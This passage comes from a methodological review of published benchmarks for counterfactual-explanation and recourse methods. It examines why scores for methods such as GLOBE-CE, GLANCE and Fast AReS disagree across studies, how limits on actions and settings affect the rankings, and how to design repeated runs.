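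The published deviations also help readers judge the paper's other claims. When Tan and colleagues removed the density guidance from their method, average validity fell on all four real datasets. The drop is convincing on the blood donor data, at about six standard errors. On Adult, validity fell from 0.901 ± 0.052 to 0.815 ± 0.132, a drop of little more than one standard error, and on HELOC the drop was less than one. Five seeds are too few to establish that the guidance helps on those two datasets.

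Ganesh and colleagues tested advice on models trained later on data from different people. They divided each dataset in half, trained a model on part of the first half, and generated advice for people that model refused. They then trained 100 models on random samples from the second half, kept those with nearly equal loss, and checked how much of the advice still worked.

In most datasets, advice with a higher survival rate tended to direct people towards regions where most outcomes are favourable and to widen the gap between groups in social burden, which is a group's average recourse cost multiplied by its refusal rate. The paper presents the five splits separately, so readers can see where these patterns fail to repeat. But each correlation is calculated across 36 combinations of method, setting and model on a single split, so the results aren't independent and the paper's significance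 markers probably overstate the evidence.

Ganesh and colleagues argue that banks should help keep advice valid by training several equally good models and choosing among them. If a random model approves a person with probability *p*, at least one of *k* independently drawn models does so with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 10, that probability is 99.9%. This guarantee applies to each person separately, but a bank has to use one model for everyone, and different people may need different models. In the experiments, choosing the best of ten models helped most when a random model kept a moderate share of the advice valid.

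### Separating the sources of variation

A better comparison would use several splits, train several models with different seeds on each split, and run every method several times on each model. With five splits, three model seeds and three method seeds, each method has 45 runs for every combination of dataset and model type. Differences between runs on the same model come from the method's sampling. Any additional differences between models on the same split come from the model seeds, and the remaining variation comes from the split, including which people are in the test set.

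If the splits were independent, the variance of the overall mean would be

*V*(split)/5 + *V*(model)/15 + *V*(method)/45.

Suppose the three sources have standard deviations of 3, 4 and 5 percentage points. The variance of the mean is then 9/5 + 16/15 + 25/45 = 3.4, which gives a standard error of 1.8 points. Giving each of the 45 runs its own split would reduce the standard error to 1.1 points. Researchers who only want a precise average should therefore use their runs on new splits, while those who want to know why results vary need repeats within each split.

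All methods should explain the same models' decisions about the same people, so that researchers can report paired differences. Suppose method A helps 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% of people in five runs, while method B helps 58%, 69%, 77%, 89% and 97%. B is better in every run, by 3 points on average with a standard deviation of 1, but reporting the results separately, as about 75 ± 16 and 78 ± 16, would make the methods look indistinguishable.

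The COMPAS results of Ahmed and colleagues are similar. On the network, the method of Wachter and colleagues had a validity of 0.74 in the main results and 0.875 in the four-draw check, while Revise had 0.70 and 0.815. Both methods scored more than 0.1 higher in the check, but the gap between them only grew from 0.04 to 0.06.

For the five datasets and three types of model in the GLANCE study, this design requires 225 trained models and 675 runs per method. The computing times in the table are estimates for one machine, based on the upper end of the run times that Kavouras and colleagues report for each method, or of the typical range for GLANCE and Fast AReS.

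| Method | Seconds per run | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBE-CE | 30 | 6 hours |
| GLANCE | 300 | 56 hours |
| Fast AReS | 400 | 75 hours |
| Group-CF | 3,500 | 27 days |
| CET, without Adult | 17,000 | 106 days |

Most runs would finish sooner, and researchers could spread them over several machines. CET is the only method here that would be difficult to include.

Ahmed and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding to run several seeds for all of their roughly 200 configurations, but their published search times for the linear models and standard networks total only about three hours on a laptop. Five repeats would take about 15 hours and 45 repeats about six days, plus the time to train the models and any generators. Scoring several hundred people instead of 50 would take longer, especially with slow local methods such as DiCE.

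## What the published comparisons found and why their scores disagree

Scores for the same method differ much more between studies than between repeated runs within one study. On HELOC with logistic regression, Fast AReS helped 92% of the refused people when Ley and colleagues tested it, but only 9.2% when Kavouras and colleagues did, using the first group's code. The comparisons also disagree about which method is best.

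### Comparisons up to 2023

CARLA, the 2021 library that ran eleven local methods on shared datasets and models, made such comparisons much easier. Ahmed and colleagues call it a pioneer, but point out that it has no systematic way to check whether its versions of the methods reproduce the originally published results. Furman and colleagues cite another 2021 benchmark of methods for tabular data, by De Oliveira and Martens, to support their complaint that rankings change from one study to the next.

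The main early comparison of global methods is in the paper that introduced GLOBE-CE. Ley and colleagues tested AReS, Fast AReS, GLOBE-CE and dGLOBE-CE on four datasets and three types of model. dGLOBE-CE, which uses three directions, had the highest or joint-highest effectiveness in 11 of the 12 combinations, and GLOBE-CE had the highest in the other. GLOBE-CE always finished within ten seconds. Fast AReS took between 9 and 127 seconds, and AReS took between 101 and about 10,000 seconds, apparently the cut-off.

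The one exception is German Credit with boosted trees, where a single direction helped 95% of people but three directions helped only 83%. Adding directions to a set can't reduce the number of people it helps, so the two figures must come from different random directions or different settings. The resulting 12-point gap is larger than many of the gaps between methods in the same study.

The comparison also put AReS at a disadvantage on cost. Ley and colleagues set the weights on its two cost terms to zero because its rules were reaching too few people, so AReS did not optimize for low cost. They say its costs were low anyway and did not vary much.

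### GLANCE

Kavouras and colleagues compared GLANCE with five other methods on five datasets and three types of model, with a budget of four actions. CET produced no result for any of the three Adult models, leaving 72 of the 75 possible comparisons. GLANCE Pareto dominated the other method in 41 and was dominated in one. In the remaining 30, each method was ahead on one of the two scores.

| Competitor | GLANCE dominates | Competitor dominates | Neither |
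|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AReS | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| CET | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Group-CF | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| GLOBE-CE | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| dGLOBE-CE | 12 | 1 | 2 |

Fast AReS avoided losing to GLANCE mainly because its average costs were low. Of GLANCE's 41 wins, 25 were against GLOBE-CE and dGLOBE-CE, so the overall result depends heavily on whether the study tested those two methods fairly.

The AAAI version attributes CET's failure on Adult to the 20-hour timeout, but the 2024 version says the run either timed out or ended with an infeasibility result from the solver. CET was also slow on HELOC with boosted trees, where it took almost five hours, while Fast AReS took 16 minutes, Group-CF and GLANCE about three minutes each, and GLOBE-CE one second.

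In 2024 Kavouras and colleagues also tested T-GLANCE, a second version of their method that the AAAI paper leaves out. T-GLANCE builds a decision tree and assigns one action to each leaf. It dominated other methods in 30 of 72 comparisons and was dominated in two.

### CEL

Furman and colleagues compared 14 methods on 18 datasets and found that none was best overall. Of the local methods, PPCEF and C-CHVAE combined high plausibility with near-perfect validity. CADEX, which adapts a technique for fooling image classifiers, made the smallest changes, and DiCE changed the fewest features. C-CHVAE took 12 seconds on average, while CEGP, which moves records towards a typical member of the favourable class, took 474 seconds.

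Among the global methods, GLOBE-CE and a one-group version of GLANCE reversed almost every decision, and GLOBE-CE made smaller changes. AReS often failed, with a validity of only 0.17 on Adult. In the test of group-wise methods, GLANCE reversed far more decisions than the rule-based method T-CREx, but T-CREx made smaller changes in the few cases where it worked.

The two studies ran GLOBE-CE and GLANCE differently, which could explain why the results for these methods seem to contradict the 13 wins in the table above. CEL evidently lets the size of the change along GLOBE-CE's direction vary from person to person. It is less clear what its version of GLANCE does. Furman and colleagues write that GLANCE, like GLOBE-CE, uses a direction "with varying magnitude", but GLANCE as published returns fixed actions, and with one group it would give everybody the same one. If CEL's version does vary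 the size of the change, its near-perfect validity is a result for a different method from the published one. If only the description is wrong, a single fixed action reversed almost every decision on several datasets, which would be remarkable.

They also write that AReS looks for one fixed change for everyone, but Rawal and Lakkaraju designed it to return up to 20 rules for different subgroups. If they restricted it to one rule, it could easily have failed for most people on Adult. In experiments by Kavouras and colleagues on the same two types of model, Fast AReS with four rules helped only about 12% of people in that dataset.

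### Recourse Bench

Ahmed and colleagues compared 27 methods and also concluded that none is best on every measure. A method's advantage can disappear when the model changes. On the linear COMPAS model, the method of Wachter and colleagues did at least as well as CoGS, another local method, on all five measures. Both found counterfactuals for all 50 people by changing a single column, but Wachter's method made smaller changes, ended closer to real records and ran faster. On the neural network, CoGS still found counterfactuals for everyone, but Wachter's method did not.

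A separate test on German Credit used four methods to generate up to five options each per person. On the neural network, DiCE's options were on average 1.07 apart and 1.10 from the person's original record. Diverse Dist., which picks from existing records, gave options that were on average 0.26 apart and 0.23 from the original. People who want options that differ a lot from each other may therefore have to accept larger changes. CEMSP, which is also meant to offer several options, found a valid change for only 38% of people on the linear model.

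Ahmed and colleagues' text doesn't always match their results. They write that Wachter's method consistently runs in under a second, but on the COMPAS and Credit data it does so only for the linear models. PROBE, the slowest method on those two datasets, took almost 13 minutes for the network trained on the Credit data.

### The same baselines in two papers

The GLOBE-CE and GLANCE studies share four datasets, three model types and several methods, so their scores can be compared directly. The table gives the effectiveness of Fast AReS, with the GLOBE-CE study's figure first in each cell and the GLANCE study's second.

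| Dataset | Logistic regression | Neural network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 82%, 62.5% | 64%, 55.0% | 83%, 59.8% |
| German Credit | 85%, 75.3% | 72%, 52.4% | 65%, 51.3% |
| Default Credit | 99%, 10.9% | 99.8%, 18.9% | 93%, 31.9% |
| HELOC | 92%, 9.2% | 52%, 12.2% | 28%, 8.5% |

The second figure is lower in all 12 settings, but the size of the drop varies by dataset. Fast AReS kept at least 70% of its earlier effectiveness on COMPAS and German Credit, but at most 35% on Default Credit and HELOC, which have many numerical features.

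The scores for dGLOBE-CE differ most in cost. On Default Credit with boosted trees, the method helped everyone at an average cost of 0.7 in the first study. In the second, it helped 97.5% of people at an average cost of 42.6, about 60 times as high.

The models are too similar to explain a difference of that size. Both studies trained 200 trees of depth 10 on Default Credit, with the same values for the three settings that control overfitting. Their logistic regressions on HELOC were also nearly the same. Ley and colleagues capped training at 2,000 iterations and reached 75% accuracy, while Kavouras and colleagues capped it at 3,000 and reached 73%.

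### Differences that the papers document

The most important documented difference between the studies is how many actions they allowed each method. Ley and colleagues let AReS return up to 20 rules and let dGLOBE-CE choose from up to 1,000 distances along each direction, while the GLANCE study limited them to four rules and two distances.

Kavouras and colleagues also ran GLOBE-CE without its limit of four distances, which shows how much of the disagreement comes from that limit. Each cell in the table gives effectiveness and average cost.

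| Dataset and model | GLOBE-CE study | GLANCE study, no limit | GLANCE study, four distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default Credit, logistic regression | 100% at 1.0 | 99.9% at 1.08 | 99.9% at 2.91 |
| Default Credit, neural network | 98.5% at 1.3 | 98.9% at 1.10 | 81.2% at 3.76 |
| Default Credit, boosted trees | 96% at 1.1 | 94.6% at 1.05 | 83.7% at 17.2 |
| HELOC, logistic regression | 100% at 0.5 | 100% at 0.44 | 99.9% at 0.66 |
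| HELOC, neural network | 93% at 4.3 | 84.3% at 2.63 | 47.2% at 20.4 |
| HELOC, boosted trees | 58% at 2.4 | 30.3% at 2.11 | 28.3% at 32.7 |

On Default Credit, the limit explains almost all of the difference between the two studies' scores. Without it, their scores differ by no more than 1.4 percentage points on effectiveness and 0.2 units on cost. On HELOC with boosted trees, GLOBE-CE helped about half as many people in the second study even without the limit, so something else must differ, perhaps the random directions or the settings for sampling them.

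Removing the limit would also change the ranking. GLOBE-CE would lose to GLANCE in three of the 15 settings instead of 13, and it would dominate GLANCE in at least four. But it would usually need far more than four actions to do so, and more than 500 in one setting.

The budget is only part of the problem for GLOBE-CE, because the limited version rarely used all of it. On Default Credit with logistic regression, the unlimited version needed an average of 4.6 distances, at a cost of 1.08. The limited version could use four but used an average of 1.6, at three times the cost. On German Credit with logistic regression, the unlimited version needed only 1.5 distances, well within the budget, and helped 71% of people, while the limited version helped 57%.

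The likely reason is how the program chooses the distances. Ley and colleagues describe them as evenly spaced from zero up to a maximum, which works well with 1,000 of them. Suppose four people need to move 1, 2, 3 and 40 units along a direction. With four evenly spaced distances of 10, 20, 30 and 40, the first three people would move 10 units and the last would move 40, for an average of 17.5, and nobody would use 20 or 30. Distances of 1, 2, 3 and 40 would lower the average to 11.5. A version of GLOBE-CE that chose its four distances to suit the people in this way would be a stronger competitor for GLANCE.

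Two other baselines differ from their original versions. One is Group-CF, which Kavouras and colleagues coded themselves because they found the original instructions ambiguous. They set it to form four groups, each containing on average a quarter of everyone the model refuses. Warren and colleagues designed the method for small groups of similar people, so applying it to groups this large is a much harder test.

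For CET, they used the original code but replaced its commercial solver, CPLEX, with Gurobi, for which they had a licence. Both solvers can find exact solutions, so the change should affect running time more than solution quality, unless the solver stops early. The change could have contributed to the failure on Adult. The limit on CET's actions may not have worked properly, since the 2024 results list seven actions for the COMPAS network, where the maximum was four.

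### Differences that have to be inferred

Kavouras and colleagues don't describe how they cut Fast AReS to four rules, but the smaller budget alone probably can't explain its drop in effectiveness. When they doubled the budget to eight rules, effectiveness on HELOC with logistic regression rose only from 9.2% to 10.9%. If the search adds the most useful rules first, each further group of four should add at most another 1.7 percentage points, so 20 rules would help at most about 16% of people. The same calculation gives a maximum of 38% for the Default Credit network, far below the 99.8% in the earlier study.

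A shorter search does not explain the difference in scores either. Fast AReS took 961 seconds on HELOC with logistic regression in the later study and 127 seconds in the earlier one, although the computers may have differed. Ley and colleagues scored their rules on the same people the rules came from, but this matters little because they report similar results on new people.

A more likely cause is that the later study ran Fast AReS without its optional second apriori search, which improves its rules for numerical features. Ley and colleagues found that this option worked best on Default Credit. Omitting it should reduce effectiveness most on datasets with many numerical features, and the later scores did fall most on those datasets. The later scores for Fast AReS on Default Credit and HELOC (8% to 32%) also resemble the earlier study's scores for the original AReS (2% to 31%). This evidence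 is circumstantial, because the later paper doesn't report the settings.

dGLOBE-CE's average cost could reach 42.6 only because the GLANCE study evidently dropped the ten-unit cost limit of Ley and colleagues. With only two distances per direction, many people then had to accept a long one.

The cost limit may also have lowered some scores in the earlier study. In that study, GLOBE-CE helped 66% of people on the COMPAS network, and Ley and colleagues say this is because the others had no recourse within ten units under that model. In the later study, GLOBE-CE without an action limit helped everyone at an average cost of 1.11. With that average, at most 11% of people can have needed more than ten units. The limit therefore can't explain the whole gap, and the two networks must differ considerably in how they classify people.

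Kavouras and colleagues seem to have varied CET's parameters within the later study. Allowing eight leaves instead of four should make its search harder, yet the eight-leaf runs were faster in all 12 settings, often taking about half as long. They may have used fewer search iterations for the larger trees.

### Scores that changed between versions of one paper

GLOBE-CE's average cost changed in all 15 settings between the 2024 and AAAI versions of the GLANCE study. It fell in the nine settings for Adult, COMPAS and Default Credit, and rose in the six for German Credit and HELOC. On COMPAS with boosted trees, for example, it fell from 9.75 to 4.73. Some of GLOBE-CE's effectiveness scores also changed, by up to five points. The other competitors' results stayed the same. The only GLANCE result that changed was its cost on Adult with boosted trees, which fell from 5.98 to 4.9.

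These revisions raised GLANCE's number of wins from 39 to 41. In 2024, GLOBE-CE had the lower cost on German Credit with logistic regression (0.75) and on HELOC with boosted trees (12.5), so GLANCE did not dominate it there. The AAAI version changes those costs to 2.27 and 32.7, and GLANCE wins both comparisons.

At least one of the older figures must have been wrong. The 2024 version gives a cost of 12.52 ± 32.48 for GLOBE-CE on HELOC with boosted trees. Costs can't be negative, and the standard deviation of five non-negative numbers with a given mean is largest when four of them are zero. For a mean of 12.52, the standard deviation can be at most 28 under either of the usual formulas. The revision therefore probably corrected a mistake, but Kavouras and colleagues do not mention the change in the AAAI paper.

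The 2024 version of GLANCE gives two different effectiveness scores for the same setting. For the German Credit network with four actions, the main results give 95.3%, while a later table comparing ways of generating candidate actions gives 99.5% with the same generator. CET (97.3%) and Group-CF (97.8%) fall between these figures, so whether they score above or below GLANCE depends on which table is used.

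### Which question each comparison answers

The GLOBE-CE study is a fair test for an auditor's purposes because it measures how well a method estimates the burden on each refused person.

The GLANCE study is a reasonable test of methods built to return a few fixed actions, such as CET and GLANCE itself. For GLOBE-CE, it tests only one way of turning directions into fixed actions, so its results are no reason for an auditor to stop using GLOBE-CE with unlimited distances.

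CEL is most useful to someone choosing a program to run on a logistic regression or a neural network, provided they check what the library's version of a method does. Recourse Bench helps with a similar choice among local methods. It includes no global methods, so its results can't settle the dispute over Fast AReS or GLOBE-CE.

### How Recourse Bench checks its methods

Ahmed and colleagues try to prevent such disagreements by checking each method against its original paper before comparing it with others. They first sort the methods into four classes by whether they could use the original code and data, following a 2021 report by Pineau and colleagues on reproducibility in machine learning.

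| Class | Code | Data | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible | Original | Original | 18 |
| Replicable | Original | Different | 0 |
| Robust | New | Original | 2 |
| Generalizable | New | Different | 7 |

The class describes the materials used for the check, not its result. Wachter's method, for instance, is in the last class, so a difference from the original paper could come from the new code, the new data or both. In the GLANCE study, the Group-CF runs on Adult would count as robust under the same classes, because Warren and colleagues demonstrated the method on that dataset. The runs on the other four datasets would count as generalizable. GLOBE-CE would count as reproducible on its original four datasets, although the results changed drastically. The classes do not account for settings such as the number of distances.

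The next step is to list each paper's main claims and rerun the experiments behind them. A method can pass even if its new scores differ slightly from the published ones. For example, if a paper claims that a method needs no access to a model's internals, a new version that works without such access supports the claim. Ahmed and colleagues leave out claims that experiments can't test, such as mathematical proofs.

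For claims about numbers, they measure the disagreement with a corrected coefficient of variation:

CV* = (1 + 1/(4*n*)) × *s*\*/|*m*|.

Here *n* is the number of results, *m* is their mean and *s*\* is their unbiased standard deviation. The first factor corrects for small samples, which tend to make results look too consistent.

For Fast AReS on HELOC with logistic regression, the two results are 92 and 9.2. Their mean is 50.6, and the usual standard deviation, which divides by *n* − 1, is 58.5. The first factor is 1 + 1/8 = 1.125, so CV* is 1.125 × 58.5/50.6 = 1.30. However, the usual standard deviation is too small on average. For two results from a bell curve, dividing it by 0.798 removes the bias and gives 73.4, which raises CV* to 1.63. Anyone comparing CV* between papers needs to know which standard deviation each paper used.

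With the second version, CV* for two non-negative results can't exceed about 2, so 1.63 indicates a very large disagreement. The two costs for dGLOBE-CE on Default Credit with boosted trees give a CV* of 1.93. The two results for Fast AReS on German Credit with logistic regression, 85% and 75.3%, give only 0.12.

A weakness of CV* is that it depends on whether percentages are reported as success rates or failure rates. If one study finds that a method succeeds for 99% of people and another finds 97%, CV* is 0.02, but if they report the same results as failure rates of 1% and 3%, it is 1.0. CV* also can't show which result is right, or whether the second team made a mistake or deliberately changed the task, as with the budget of four actions.

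### Authors who test their own methods

The GLOBE-CE study found GLOBE-CE and its variant best, and the GLANCE study found GLANCE best. This needn't involve dishonesty, since researchers know how to get good results from their own method, usually design it for the task they test it on, and have less reason to spend weeks improving a competitor. Ley and colleagues complained that AReS was originally compared with "notably weak" competitors that had received an unknown amount of tuning, and their own method, GLOBE-CE, later received similar treatment.

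Both teams also did things that helped their competitors. Ley and colleagues created Fast AReS, which raised the effectiveness of AReS on HELOC with logistic regression from 4.8% to 92%. Kavouras and colleagues published results for GLOBE-CE without a limit, although these make GLANCE's lead look much smaller. They also kept DiCE as the source of GLANCE's candidate actions in their main results, even though another source did best in 41 of 60 tests.

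Researchers with no method to promote have no incentive to favour one when they run a benchmark, and testing every method on the same models and refused people removes several accidental differences. Ahmed and colleagues introduce no method of their own. CEL is only partly neutral because its authors helped develop PPCEF, one of the benchmark's highly rated methods.

Neutral authors still have to choose settings for many programs that they didn't write. Using the published defaults, as Recourse Bench does, favors methods whose defaults happen to suit the chosen datasets. Neutral authors can also make mistakes that a method's own authors would notice. A method that has been checked against its original paper may still not work properly in a new experiment. ROAR, RBR and PROBE are all in the reproducible class, yet they are among the methods that changed immutable features on COMPAS.

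The developers of a competing method could check for such mistakes before publication and supply their own settings. The dispute over Fast AReS would be easy to investigate this way, because Ley and colleagues published search thresholds for HELOC. Someone could run Fast AReS with those thresholds on each of the five HELOC logistic regressions from the GLANCE study, once with four rules and once with 20. At 127 seconds per run, the ten runs would take about 21 minutes.
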